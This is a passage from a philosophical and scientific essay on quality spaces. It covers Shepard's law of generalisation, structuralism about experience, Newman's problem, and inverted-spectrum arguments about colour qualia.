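If an animal knew the region's exact length, its generalisation would fall in a straight line to zero with distance from the known item. When the length is uncertain, generalisation drops steeply near the known item and then levels out. Shepard and Kannappan state in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* that any reasonable weights on the possible lengths make this curve approximately exponential.

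The theory also explains how distances combine across dimensions. If regions that extend far along one dimension have tended over evolutionary history to extend far along the other, the averaging gives the ordinary straight-line distance, so differences of 3 and 4 make a distance of 5. If the extents have been unrelated, the differences add up to 7.

For Shepard, generalisation is a decision that two distinguishable things are probably of the same kind, not just a failure to tell them apart. An animal may see that a red apple and a green one differ and still treat both as food. This fits the region account, in which members of a region can be distinguishable.

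### The evidence for the curve

To test the law, Shepard needed distances in the animal's own space, because distances in physical units give the wrong answer, as they do for violet and red. He estimated them with a version of multidimensional scaling that assumes only that generalisation falls as distance grows. The shape of the fall is estimated from the data.

One of the data sets came from pigeons. Blough describes how Guttman and Kalish rewarded the birds for pecking a key lit at 550 nanometres, then stopped the rewards and counted pecks at other wavelengths. Another set came from people who judged the similarity of 14 spectral colours. An exponential curve fitted both sets closely, with its steepness as the only adjustable number. The human colours also fell on a circle, although the method did not require one. Shepard found the same curve for geometric shapes, speech sounds and Morse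 code signals, and *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* extends it to bees searching near a landmark.

These stimuli were few and simple. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables, and collected or reanalysed 605,019 judgements. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were. Others learned that one pictured animal had a fictitious enzyme and rated how likely the other was to have it. The exponential curve fit better than a straight line in all six comparisons, but a quadratic curve with the same number of adjustable values fit about as well. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the curve falls steeply and then levels out than that it is exactly exponential.

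Things that look alike do not always share hidden properties. The similarity ratings and the enzyme ratings correlated at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables, though noise in the vegetable ratings accounts for some of the difference. A space that is good for judging looks may be a poor guide to chemistry, and an animal that needs to judge both may need more than one space.

The strongest evidence against Shepard's exponential curve concerns its peak. Nosofsky (1988) reported data from identification and categorisation tasks that fitted a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, curve, which is flat near zero distance where an exponential has a sharp peak. Staddon and Reid (1990), in *On the Dynamics of Generalization*, also note that experimental data are often Gaussian, and propose a simple diffusion process that could produce both shapes. Noise could also explain the Gaussian shape. If the internal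 state for the same berry varies a little from one occasion to the next, this blurs the sharp peak, most noticeably when the stimuli are very close together. Shepard's account of what animals infer could then still be right, but the measured curve would no longer be universal.

### A curve that comes from limited capacity

Chris Sims derived the same law in 2018 without consequential regions. Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, treats perception as a channel that can carry only so many bits. A stimulus x goes in and a perceived value y comes out, and a mistake has a cost L(x, y). The best channel of a given capacity is the one with the lowest average cost. A standard result in information theory gives its form: the probability of perceiving y when x is present is

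p(y|x) = p(y) e^(−βL(x, y)) / Z(x),

where p(y) is how often the channel gives y overall, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is larger when the channel has more capacity. Costly errors are exponentially rare.

To measure generalisation, Sims multiplies the probability of taking x for y by that of taking y for x, divides by the product of the probabilities of perceiving each correctly, and takes the square root. The p and Z terms cancel. If errors in both directions have the same loss and correct perceptions have none, the result is e^(−βL(x, y)), which is Shepard's law with the loss from a mistake in place of distance.

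Sims fitted this model to nine published experiments on tastes, colours, line lengths, loudness, vibrations and other stimuli. Typical errors were little more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This close fit is only limited evidence for the model, because Sims inferred the costs from the same mistakes that the model then had to fit. Other tests are stricter. In a classic experiment, people identified consonants through six levels of noise. More noise lets less information through, and the model predicted how much the curve would flatten at each level without further adjustment. In an experiment on loudness, listeners lost more points for overestimating than for underestimating, and their mistakes became lopsided to match. Shepard's distances are the same in both directions, so they cannot produce this asymmetry. However, listeners may have heard the tones as before and only lowered their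 answers, so the experiment does not show that the payoffs changed how loud the tones sounded.

The curve also appears when one plots how often JPEG compression replaces one pixel value with another. Sims takes this as support, since JPEG too has to limit the number of bits it uses.

The two derivations complement each other in the region account. Shepard explains why an animal should apply what it learned about one thing to others, even when it can tell them apart, and Sims explains why it should use its limited precision where mistakes are most harmful.

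### The shape of a region

Shepard provisionally assumed that the region for a basic kind of thing is connected, meaning that one could change any apple into any other step by step and it would remain an apple throughout. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, made the stronger claim that natural properties, the kind worth having a word for, are convex regions. In a convex region, anything between two members is also a member. A crescent is connected but not convex, because a straight line between its tips passes outside it. *Concept Formation*, a related paper from Lund, gives the example of time, which the point "now" divides into the regions "past" and "future". The past is convex because any moment between two past moments is also past.

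A nervous system can divide a space into convex regions using little memory. Suppose an animal stores one typical example of each category and assigns every new item to the category with the nearest example. The points closer to example A than to example B all lie on one side of a straight boundary, and a region enclosed by such boundaries is always convex. The animal can then sort an unlimited number of items by remembering a few examples.

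In *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets* (2010), Gerhard Jäger tested whether colour words pick out convex regions, using the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages named 330 coloured chips. He statistically removed much of the variation between individual speakers, then looked for the convex regions in CIELAB colour space that best matched each vocabulary. These regions classified more than nine-tenths of the chips correctly. But most of the chips were the most saturated available, so the test covers the surface of the colour space much better than its interior.

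Convexity alone doesn't determine where the boundaries should go. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Compression in Color Naming and Its Evolution*, applied the same branch of information theory that Sims used. A vocabulary with one colour word has zero complexity but tells a listener nothing about the colour, and adding words, up to one for every chip, can make it more precise but also more complex. For each level of complexity, measured in bits, they calculated the maximum accuracy with which a listener could recover the colour the speaker had in mind. The survey's languages and English fell short of the theoretical limit by only about 0.2 bits on average, and most did better than artificial vocabularies made by rotating their categories around the hue circle.

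Both studies take the spacing of colours as given, since CIELAB describes how people already see. They are good evidence that people divide the space usefully once they have it, but not evidence about how the space got its spacing or why anyone feels anything in it, which is a separate question for an evolutionary account.

### Point, small region or category

Colour words pose a problem for step 4 of the region account, which identifies a quale with being in a region. English has eleven basic colour terms and some languages in the survey have only a few, but nobody concludes that speakers of those languages see only a few colours. By common estimates, people can tell apart millions of colours side by side, but their memory for colour is far coarser. When Halsey and Chapanis (1951) showed people spectral lights one at a time, they could learn to identify only about ten hues almost without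 error. The philosopher Diana Raffman called this limit the memory constraint. It is therefore unclear whether the quale is the exact point, a small region of indistinguishable shades, or the whole category.

The category "red" is too large to be a quale. Scarlet and crimson are both red but look different, and if the quale were simply redness, nothing in the experience would account for the difference.

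A single point in the space is too small to be a useful region. Neural responses vary from moment to moment, so looking twice at the same tomato almost never produces exactly the same state. If every point were a separate quale, the look of the tomato would constantly change in ways no one could notice or use. Qualia would then no longer be useful regions, since nothing depends on differences so small.

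That leaves small regions, but grouping shades that look the same leads to a contradiction. Suppose two shades look the same whenever they are less than one unit apart. Shades at 0 and 0.7 then match, and so do shades at 0.7 and 1.4, but 0 and 1.4 do not. If matching shades share a quale, then 0 and 1.4 must have the same quale even though they look different. The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed that two shades have the same quale only if they match exactly the same other shades. This avoids the contradiction, because 0.7 matches 1.4 and 0 does not, so 0 and 0.7 have different qualia. But on a continuous scale, for any two shades there is a third that matches only one of them, so each quale shrinks to a point again.

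The best reply is that the space can be divided into regions in more than one way. A system can use a state's location only to a limited precision, which depends on the task. Comparing two fruits side by side takes more precision than remembering which tree to return to tomorrow, because one fruit may be only slightly riper. The region account already allows this, since its regions are relative to a purpose. The particular look of scarlet then corresponds to a small neighbourhood with blurred edges around the state, and its redness to the larger region around that neighbourhood. An experience can have both at once. Fleming and Shea likewise see reasons to think that people experience relations between colours as well as their categories, so that a shade can look red and also a little more orange than the one beside it.

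Usefulness doesn't fully explain the finest grain of the space, because noise in the cones and nerves helps set it. But a nervous system can still be more precise in some parts of the space than in others, as Sims's model implies, and learning can change which parts those are. Shepard and Kannappan demonstrated this with a small simulated network that learned ten classifications in succession over 20 stimuli, such as tones of rising pitch, with the boundaries always in the same place. When the network then learned a new response to a single stimulus, it generalised less across those boundaries than it had before. Practice had stretched the space there, though much more slowly than the network learned the classifications.

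The reply limits the account, because a defender can no longer explain a particular shade of scarlet by the advantage of having precisely that shade. Selection and learning act on the spacing across the whole space and on the larger groupings within it, so any explanation of a single shade has to refer to its place among the others.

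## Whether a quale is nothing but its position in the space

If the region account can explain a particular shade of scarlet only by its place among the other shades, perhaps the shade is nothing more than its place. Describing how scarlet looks would then mean describing how it resembles and differs from every other colour the person could see. This would settle the which-question, because any state in the same place would have to feel the same.

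### Building the space from discriminations

Austen Clark and the philosopher David Rosenthal each proposed a way to construct a quality space from what a person can tell apart. *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* (Kleiner, 2024) examines both. Clark's method uses two tasks. In the first, the subject says whether two stimuli look different. Stimuli that match each other, and match exactly the same other stimuli, count as a single quality, as Goodman proposed. In the second, the subject says which of two stimuli is more like a third. These answers rank pairs by similarity, with red and orange, for instance, ranked as more alike than red and blue. Multidimensional scaling then turns this ranking into a map with distances.

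Kleiner objects to identifying a quale with its position on the map. People can feel that orange is closer to red than blue is, but the map adds exact distances, which nobody feels, and infinitely many points that match no quality in the experiment. The only justification Kleiner can think of for these additions is mathematical convenience. Anyone who says that a quale is a position on the map therefore has to explain which features of the map belong to experience and which come from how psychologists draw it.

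Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, starts from just noticeable differences, the smallest differences between stimuli that a person can detect. The distance between two qualities is the smallest number of such steps between them. For example, a certain orange might be 6 steps from a certain red, and a green 40 steps from that red. On this account, mental qualities are the properties of perceptual states that let a person make these discriminations, and a quality's location relative to the others makes it the quality it is.

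To count the steps, an experimenter has to change a stimulus gradually. Kleiner notes that what counts as gradual depends on how the experimenter orders the stimuli, so different orderings can give different spaces. Rosenthal replied that physical reality has only one correct ordering. Kleiner accepts this in theory but doubts that anyone could use that ordering in a laboratory.

Rosenthal's definition of a quality does not mention consciousness, and he holds that people can have mental qualities without being conscious of them. One piece of evidence is an experiment by Diana Raffman (2011) in which people looked at pairs of adjacent coloured patches that sometimes differed, but always by less than they could consciously notice. Whenever someone judged a pair to be the same, a disk appeared, and the person adjusted its hue to match the patches. The hues they chose varied roughly with the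 wavelengths of the patches, even though they had judged the patches in each pair to be the same. Their perceptual states evidently differed in ways they did not notice.

A critic could say that only the differences people notice are qualities, and that the rest is neural processing. Rosenthal replies that the same processing could then do the discriminating in conscious cases too, so conscious qualities would play no role in it. Some critics will accept that result. But if Rosenthal is right, unconscious states also have positions in the space, so a state's position can't be what makes it conscious. He therefore needs a separate theory of what does, and his theory is that a state is conscious when the person is conscious of being in it.

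### A map, a method and a metaphysical claim

People who work with quality spaces may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that experiences form a quality space. Fleming and Shea report general agreement on this for sensory experiences. Researchers have also built similarity spaces for faces and emotions, though it is less clear in those cases that people are judging only how the experiences feel.

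Another claim, about method, is that the map helps researchers find the neural basis of experience. One example is the argument that V4, unlike V1, contributes to colour experience because its activity has the right structure. Fleming and Shea point out that this reasoning would work even if the similarities between experiences were not part of what those experiences are.

Kleiner doubts the method's assumption that some brain structure must mirror the structure of experience. The code of a computer game produces a detailed visual scene, but nothing in the code is laid out like the scene. A brain area could likewise produce the colour space without resembling it, in which case a jumbled layout in V1 would not rule V1 out. A defender could answer that the computer's pattern of lit pixels does share the scene's layout, and that the method looks for the brain's equivalent. But this assumes that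 the brain has an equivalent, which Kleiner asks defenders to justify.

Structuralism is much bolder than either, holding that an experience's relations to other experiences are all there is to its quality. Sascha Fink, Lukas Kob and Holger Lyre were sympathetic to this claim in their 2021 paper but confined themselves to the method. Lyre's *Neurophenomenal structuralism* (2022) defends the full claim, and Negro's *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research* (2025) opposes it.

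Lyre assumes that an experience's place in the quality space fully determines its specific quality, and that the structure of the brain's states mirrors the structure of that space. Mathematically, this mirroring is a homomorphism, a mapping from neural states to qualities that preserves relations. For example, if one neural state lies between two others, its quality lies between theirs. Several neural states can map to the same quality, which allows for differences between brains and changes within them.

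Lyre's main argument for structuralism is that the opposite view cannot explain why orange is more like red than like blue. On that view, colour qualities are intrinsic, meaning that each is what it is regardless of the others. Clark had also rejected it: "Qualitative properties seem to be intrinsic properties, but they are not." But intrinsic properties can resemble one another. A 10-centimetre stick is closer in length to an 11-centimetre stick than to a 20-centimetre one because of the length each has by itself. Colours could likewise resemble one another because of what each is like. Lyre claims only that structuralism is more plausible, not that the argument proves it.

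Lyre also holds that to see red is both to be at a certain location among the possible colour experiences and to be the target of some general mechanism of consciousness. Lyre leaves that mechanism to other theories, so structuralism on its own explains only which experience someone is having.

A position in the space can single out a quality only if no other quality shares that position. Lyre gives the example of three points whose distances from one another are 3, 4 and 5 metres. The distances are enough to identify each point, since only one of them is 3 metres from one neighbour and 4 from the other. If all three distances were 4 metres, nothing would distinguish the points. Kleiner's test for this uses automorphisms, which are reshufflings of a space's points that preserve all their relations. Structuralism about a space is true only if its sole automorphism is the one that leaves every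 point where it is. A perfectly even colour circle would fail, because rotating it would move the colours but preserve their relations. Whether human colour space is uneven enough to pass matters for the old puzzle about people whose colours are inverted.

### A creature that sees one flash

Fleming and Shea distinguish two ways in which a quality space could show up in experience. On the "instantiated relations" version, people experience similarities only among the qualities they are experiencing at the time. Someone who looks at a lime beside a lemon experiences how the two colours differ, but not how either differs from purple. Fleming and Shea compare this to a mercury thermometer, whose possible readings form an ordered scale, though a reading of 20 degrees shows only that temperature.

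On the "whole-structure" version, the entire space affects how each experience feels. An experience is like the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is relative to everything else on the screen. A larger or smaller map would give the dot a different meaning. Similarly, if a person's range of possible colours were different, even in a part of the space far from red, red would feel different.

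The two versions have different implications for a creature, described by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, that could only ever experience a single flash of light. On the whole-structure version, the flash would not look any particular colour to the creature, because there are no other colours for it to be like or unlike. On the instantiated-relations version, the flash could look red, but the creature would not experience it as redder than something else.

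On the whole-structure version, a quale depends on the experiences a subject could have, even if it never has them. A person who had lived in total darkness and then saw one red flash would still have a visual system capable of other colours, so the flash might look red even on this version. The creature has no such capacity. One might object that experiences nobody has had can't affect how a flash feels now. The structuralist can reply that the present state of the nervous system affects it, including connections that would respond differently to other lights.

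It is hard to say what would make the creature's flash red, because the creature does not sort, compare or remember anything by colour, and a blue flash would have played the same part in its life. This supports the whole-structure version only for someone who already thinks that a colour quality must make some such difference. If qualities are intrinsic, the flash could be red even though nothing else about the creature depended on it. The region account supports the whole-structure version, at least for colour, because a creature that never treats any two lights differently has no colour regions.

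Lyre accepts what the whole-structure version implies for real people. He compares the space to an elastic web, in which a change anywhere can shift everything else. People with red-green colour blindness would then experience every colour differently from other people, including blue and yellow. The same reasoning implies that the monkeys given a third cone pigment gained new colours and also saw their old ones change.

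Lyre's other example is hearing, which loses the highest pitches with age. Pitches that used to sound high come to sound very high, and people usually do not notice, because the whole web has changed rather than a single experience within it. But the example fits the rival view equally well. The notes may sound just as they did, while the person now uses "very high" for the top of a smaller range. If people do not notice the shift, we cannot tell which view is right by asking them.

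Fleming and Shea instead suggest using brain stimulation or training to alter part of the space of neural activity. If the whole structure affected each experience, this would be a problem for theories on which sensory information becomes conscious only when another part of the brain represents it again in full. That other part would have to represent the whole space, not just the current colour. Theories that locate experience in the sensory areas could explain this more easily.

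### Newman's problem

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the physical world. He pointed out that any collection of things can be given any structure, if it has the right number of members.

In the earlier example of colour judgements, red, yellow, green and blue formed a square, with neighbours 5 apart and opposite corners about 7 apart. We can give a toothache, the taste of sugar, the smell of mint and the sound of middle C the same structure by defining a "gap" between them. The gap is 5 between toothache and sugar, sugar and mint, mint and middle C, and middle C and toothache, and 7 between the other two pairs. A structuralist who claims only that some relation arranges the colours in a square is therefore saying no more than that there are four of them, because such a relation exists for any four experiences.

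The structuralist can naturally reply that the gap is an invention, whereas people really feel the similarity between red and orange. This is a good reply, but it relies on more than structure. The relation has to be of a particular kind, and the structuralist has to say which kind.

Lyre considers a version of the problem about the brain's access to the world. Sense organs convert light, pressure and chemicals into the same kind of nerve signal, so the brain receives only patterns of difference, and it is unclear how these could be about anything in particular. Lyre follows Russell's reply to Newman, that we have direct contact with some relations in space and time. Two successive taps at different places on the arm excite different nerve fibres in turn, so the brain's signals preserve the order and separation of the taps. Colours don't differ in place or time, but the senses overlap. A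 black surface in the sun looks dark and feels hot, which links colour to a sense more directly tied to space and time.

Kleiner observes that this helps to explain how a subject can represent the world, but does not settle what a theorist means by saying that experience has a certain structure. *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* (Kleiner, 2024) proposes a stricter meaning. Each relation in the mathematical structure must correspond to a feature of experience that persists through every change of experience that preserves the relation and disappears with every change that does not. Suppose someone sees red next to orange and notices a likeness. The likeness remains if the colours change to orange and yellow, which are also neighbours, but disappears if they change to red and green. No feature of experience comes and goes in this way with the invented gap, so the gap does not count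 as part of the structure of experience.

With people, a theorist could point and say "I mean the likeness you notice there". This is impossible with an animal that has no language, so Kleiner wants a general condition. He himself worries about how much a structure's symmetries can reveal about it. Two irregular spaces with very different shapes may both have no symmetries. The condition also does less for structuralism than for the study of quality spaces, because it presupposes that the points are felt qualities and that a person feels the likeness between them. It therefore does not let a structuralist say what feeling red consists in using only mathematics.

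Giulio Tononi and colleagues' integrated information theory also identifies quality with structure, but it is not functionalist. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects within a set of units, such as neurons, whatever their function. On this theory, red feels as it does because of its own internal structure, not its relations to other colours, so Lyre calls the theory the opposite of structuralism. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) offers internal structure as an answer to Newman's problem, but Kleiner argues that the theory faces the problem itself until it can match its mathematics to felt qualities. The theory is most developed for felt space and time. Its account of colour is still a proof of concept, because nobody can break redness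 into parts by introspection and the calculations for real neural tissue are too demanding.

### Red, blue and (1, 0, 1)

In *Phenomenal Structuralism*, Chalmers (2012) argues that a structural description of experience either leaves the quality unspecified or includes it under another name. For simplicity, he supposes that all experience is visual. Two numbers give a location in the visual field, three give the colour there, and a whole experience assigns a colour to every location. The argument then depends on how the description characterizes the axes.

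If a description of an experience by its coordinates in the space labels the colour axes as redness, blueness and brightness, anyone who knows what redness and blueness are like can work out what the experience is like. They can do so only because the description uses the concept of redness, which is not a structural concept. If the axes are identified only as colour axes, (1, 0, 1) is pure red when their order is red, blue, brightness, and pure blue when it is blue, red, brightness. If they are identified only as dimensions of experience, the description might fit a spread of sounds across a two-dimensional field as well as a spread of colours.

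A structuralist can reply that (1, 0, 1) is only a label for a position, and that the position consists of all the relations between that colour and the others. If red and blue have different patterns of relations, the order of the axes does not matter. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) shows how this can work in an artificial system. Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with ten output units, one for each digit, and then tried to identify which unit stood for which digit using only the similarities between the units' connections. For each network, a program tried all 3,628,800 assignments of digits to units and chose the one that best matched an average of five networks whose labels were known.

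When Lässig trained the networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the program identified every unit correctly. Without dropout it was right 38% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, though both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. With only two units the program did no better than guessing, because A is as similar to B as B is to A. A rich and irregular structure can therefore be enough to identify each of its members, but a network can perform just as well without such a structure.

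But the program needed five networks with known labels. Similarly, someone who already knows what colours look like could use a full table of relations to find out which entry is red. Chalmers's deeper objection is that someone who does not already know, such as Jackson's scientist in the black-and-white room, could learn the whole table and still not know what seeing a rose is like. Chalmers thinks the most consistent structuralist would adopt the most minimal description, in which the axes are merely dimensions of experience, and deny that it leaves anything out. That structuralist also has to hold that the difference between seeing and hearing is ultimately a difference in structure.

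In a note added in 2022, Chalmers endorses a moderate structuralism as a method, with the structure of experience as the core of the science of consciousness. On this method, researchers can still study other properties, for example by looking for the neural correlates of redness. He also thinks it implausible that we could know only the structure of experience if it had other qualities too. It may be reasonable to think this about matter, whose nature is hidden, but a person who sees red plausibly does know what it is like.

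### Structure and use

Similar structures turn up almost everywhere, so similarity alone cannot make one thing represent another. Lyre gives the example of a map in someone's brain that happens to have the same layout as a crater on the moon. If the person has never been there or used the resemblance, the map does not represent the crater. Lyre therefore also requires that the structure have the right causal connection to what it represents, and that the system be able to exploit the resemblance successfully.

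These conditions seem to conflict with the idea that position alone determines quality. Suppose two animals have the same two-receptor eyes as in the toy example, but one looks for ripe fruit and the other for shade. Their eyes have the same representation space, and the same fruit puts both at the same point. But the fruit-seeker divides one response by the other, while the shade-seeker adds them, so they tell different things apart. On Rosenthal's theory, their qualities could therefore differ even though their positions in the space are the same.

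A structuralist can answer that the structure also includes the later stages of processing. Dividing and adding produce states that form different spaces, and the animals occupy different positions in those spaces. This seems right, but the structure then includes what each stage does with the signals from the one before. Such a structure is hard to distinguish from the causal role that functionalists have in mind, and a quale would then be a position in a space only because of how the rest of the system uses the space.

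## Whether two people could share a structure and differ in their colours

If a quale is a position in a space because of how the rest of the system uses that space, then two people whose colour states have the same causal role must see the same colours. John Locke described an apparent counterexample in 1690. Suppose ripe tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, and vice versa, with every other colour adjusted to fit. Both learned the word "red" from parents who pointed at tomatoes, so both call tomatoes red. Both stop at red lights, and both think orange is closer to red than to green. It seems they could talk about colour all their lives without discovering the difference.

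Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum. Peter Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, uses the names Invert and Nonvert for the two people. The case gives an argument against functionalism:

1. If functionalism is true, experiences with the same causal role have the same quality.
2. Invert and Nonvert are possible. Their experiences of a tomato could have the same causes and effects but differ in quality.
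3. Therefore, functionalism is false.

The argument is valid, so a functionalist has to deny that Invert and Nonvert are possible. It concerns only the which-question, because Invert and Nonvert both have experiences in the scenario.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* lists physicalism as another target of inverted-qualia arguments. An argument against physicalism needs Invert and Nonvert to be physically identical, while an argument against functionalism allows their brains to differ, as long as the difference doesn't affect the causal role of their colour states. Defenders of the region account can therefore disagree about Invert. An identity theorist who ties red to a particular kind of neural activity can accept that Invert exists, if Invert's brain responds to tomatoes with the activity that Nonvert's brain has for grass.

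### Swaps that preserve every similarity

In *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, the vision scientist Stephen Palmer worked out which colour swaps could go undetected. He first assumed that the two people have the same set of colour experiences, attached to different objects. An undetectable swap then has to be a symmetry of colour space, one of Kleiner's automorphisms, which moves the colours but preserves how similar each pair is.

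A perfect hue circle has many symmetries. Suppose red is at 0°, yellow at 90°, green at 180° and blue at 270°, and the dissimilarity of two hues is the angle between them. Suppose also that whenever Nonvert sees the hue at angle θ, Invert sees the hue at 180° − θ. This swaps red with green and orange (45°) with yellow-green (135°), but leaves yellow and blue unchanged. When the two look at an orange and a tomato, Nonvert sees orange and red, while Invert sees yellow-green and green. Both pairs are 45° apart. Subtracting two angles from 180° never changes the gap between them, so no question about similarity could reveal the swap.

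Any other reflection of the circle would also work, and so would any rotation. Palmer reads Locke's case as a reflection, in which one person sees the rainbow's colours in reverse order.

People can report more about colours than how similar they look. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, but one shade of red looks pure, with no trace of yellow or blue. There are also a pure yellow, green and blue. Someone with a reversed rainbow would see pure red when looking at things everyone calls purple, and would therefore say that purple is pure and red is a mixture. Only eight of the reflections and rotations send every pure hue to a pure hue. One of these leaves every colour unchanged, and another swaps red and green.

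### A lopsided space

The hue circle leaves out lightness. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone who saw the two colours swapped would call the most vivid blue paint lighter than the most vivid yellow paint. The only way to hide the difference would be to swap black and white too.

Even swapping both yellow with blue and black with white might be detectable. On an invented scale from 0 for black to 100 for white, if vivid yellow is at 70 and vivid blue at 30, yellow is as far from white as blue is from black, so the double swap preserves both distances. If yellow is at 80 instead, it is 20 from white while blue is still 30 from black, and careful measurement would reveal the swap. Palmer therefore calls the symmetries of human colour space approximate. He finds three: swapping red with green, swapping both yellow with blue and black with white, and making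 all of these swaps at once.

Evidence from colour words may rule out even these three. English has basic words for orange, purple and pink, but not for yellow-green, blue-green or light green. Someone with red and green swapped would have a basic word for what others experience as yellow-green and none for what others experience as orange. That ought to seem odd to them if the words reflect natural divisions in experience. Palmer doubts that this would show up in behaviour, because a lifetime of using the words might make any division seem natural. The philosopher C. L. Hardin, who brought much of this evidence into the debate, also pointed out that red and yellow seem warm while green and blue seem cool, so someone with red and green swapped would experience the colour of a ripe tomato as cool instead of warm.

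Hardin thinks facts like these make the explanatory gap smaller than it seems, because a theorist cannot reassign colour qualities to brain states at will. Nicholas Unwin, in *Why Do Colours Look The Way They Do?*, agrees that philosophers have exaggerated the gap but draws a dualist conclusion. People usually reject dualism because they think it explains nothing, but Unwin argues that a smaller gap makes a kind of dualism scientifically respectable.

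Lopsidedness also only partly answers the original worry, because it rules out only rearrangements of a shared set of colours. Palmer points out that two people might not share a set. One person's colours could all be more vivid than the other's, while the other person is more sensitive to small differences, so that both can tell the same shades apart. One person's colour experiences could even be of a kind the other has never had, arranged in the same lopsided shape. Palmer therefore proposes an "isomorphism constraint", on which behaviour can reveal the structure of a person's experiences but not what the experiences are like beyond that structure.

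Robert Van Gulick (1999) replied in *Out of sight but not out of mind* that the constraint is not a problem for functionalists, who argue for the same limit. He added that colour experience depends on relations outside colour space as well as within it. If seeing red is also linked to warmth, blood and alarm, for example, an undetectable swap would have to preserve those links too.

### Creatures with an even colour space

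A defender of the inverted-spectrum argument can grant that no human could have an undetectable inversion, because functionalism is meant to apply to every possible mind, including the silicon Martian's. If there could be a species with a perfectly symmetrical colour circle, and two of its members could have inverted colours relative to each other, functionalism is false, whatever the shape of human colour space. Jonathan Cohen argues along these lines in his reply to Palmer, *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism*.

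Kalderon and Hilbert (2000), in *Color and the Inverted Spectrum*, argue that every possible version of the inverted-spectrum argument is unsound. On their theory, what a colour experience is like depends on which colour it represents, and which colour it represents depends on its role in the perceiver's mind. States with the same role would then feel the same, including in a species with an even colour circle. The theory gives functionalists a consistent answer, but it is so close to functionalism that anyone who finds Invert possible is likely to reject it too.

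Others, including Alex Byrne and David Hilbert in 1997, have argued that inversion is incoherent. Cohen, in an abstract reproduced in a Simon Fraser University bibliography, wished they were right but thought their strategy could not succeed. Littlejohn, in *On the Coherence of Inversion*, argues that a proof of this kind proves too much, and that someone sympathetic to functionalism can reasonably remain agnostic. Ross (1999), in *An externalist approach to understanding color experience*, objects that Palmer's undetectable swaps depend on the assumption that what is inside a perceiver determines what the experience is like. If colour experience is partly a relation to coloured things outside the perceiver, Invert and Nonvert may see the same colour because they are related in the same way to the same tomatoes.

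The even circle is a bigger problem for a pure structuralist than for a functionalist. It fails Kleiner's test because the pattern of distances alone does not distinguish a tomato's hue from that of grass. A structuralist has to either deny that a creature could have such a space or add something to the pattern. Chalmers thinks that some version of the inverted spectrum will be a problem for every structuralist account of experience, and he treats his (1, 0, 1) example as one such version.

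A functionalist can add causes and effects to the structure, and tell the two states apart because one responds to tomatoes and the other to grass. But then Invert's state when looking at a tomato counts as an experience of red, because tomatoes cause it and it has all the usual effects. Someone who thinks Invert really sees green will reject this. The two sides disagree about whether there is any fact about Invert's experience beyond its role, and measuring the shape of colour space cannot settle that.

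### Swapped pigments

Martine Nida-Rümelin argued in 1996 that some people may really have swapped colours, a condition she called pseudonormal vision. Palmer explains the idea with the genetics of red-green colour blindness. Some people have a gene that puts the M pigment in their L cones, and others have a gene that puts the L pigment in their M cones. Either way, both kinds of cone contain the same pigment, so the person has no red-green signal. Someone who inherited both genes would have the two pigments swapped.

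The sunlit fruit from the earlier example produces a response of 60 from the L pigment and 30 from the M pigment, so an ordinary eye, which subtracts M from L, gets 30. If both kinds of cone contain the M pigment, the difference is 30 − 30 = 0, and if both contain the L pigment, it is 60 − 60 = 0. If the pigments are swapped, the difference is 30 − 60 = −30. In an ordinary eye, a negative signal comes from things like leaves. If that signal produces an experience of green in everyone, a person with swapped pigments sees green when looking at ripe fruit and has always called that experience "red".

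If each gene occurred in one man in a hundred, and the two were independent, about one man in ten thousand would have both. Palmer thinks such people should exist. Nobody has ever found one, and he takes this as a sign that the swap would be very hard to detect from behaviour, but it is equally compatible with there being no such people.

If such people exist, we would have to choose between two attractive principles. The first is that the same neural state produces the same experience in different people, which implies that the person with swapped pigments sees green. Functionalists hold instead that the same causal role gives the same experience, so the person sees red.

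But the pigment swap may not change the brain's colour states. As far as biologists know, L and M cones differ only in their pigment. If so, an "L cone" with the M pigment is an M cone, and the person thought to be inverted has an ordinary eye with a different arrangement of cones. Kotani and Ng's simulated cortex learned to identify cone types from their signals, without being given labels. A brain that learned this way would identify the cones correctly whichever gene produced the pigment, and the fruit would produce the usual signal. The case for pseudonormal vision therefore depends on early wiring that treats some cones as L cones regardless of what they respond to.

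Palmer also imagines a drug, "invertacillin", that swaps the pigments of an adult. If the drug left memory and language unchanged, the person would notice at once that blood looked green. A functionalist can agree, because the person's colour states now have different causes. The case is harder if the person adapts over the years, so that they again call blood red without thinking and remember it as always having looked this way. A functionalist would say that blood looks red to them again. An opponent could say that it still looks green and they have forgotten the difference, and we could not tell from the person's reports which of them was right.

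### Matching colours without labels

The usual ways of comparing two people's colour spaces, such as representational similarity analysis, assume that one person's red corresponds to the other's red. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) instead removed the labels and looked for the matching of colours that made the two structures agree best.

They recruited people online who had typical colour vision or described themselves as colour blind, and excluded those who gave inattentive or inconsistent answers. They also gave the colour-blind group a test with numbers hidden in patterns of dots, and removed people who did too well on it to be red-green colour blind or seemed to be faking. This left 426 colour-typical and 257 colour-blind participants, most of whom probably had some form of red-green deficiency.

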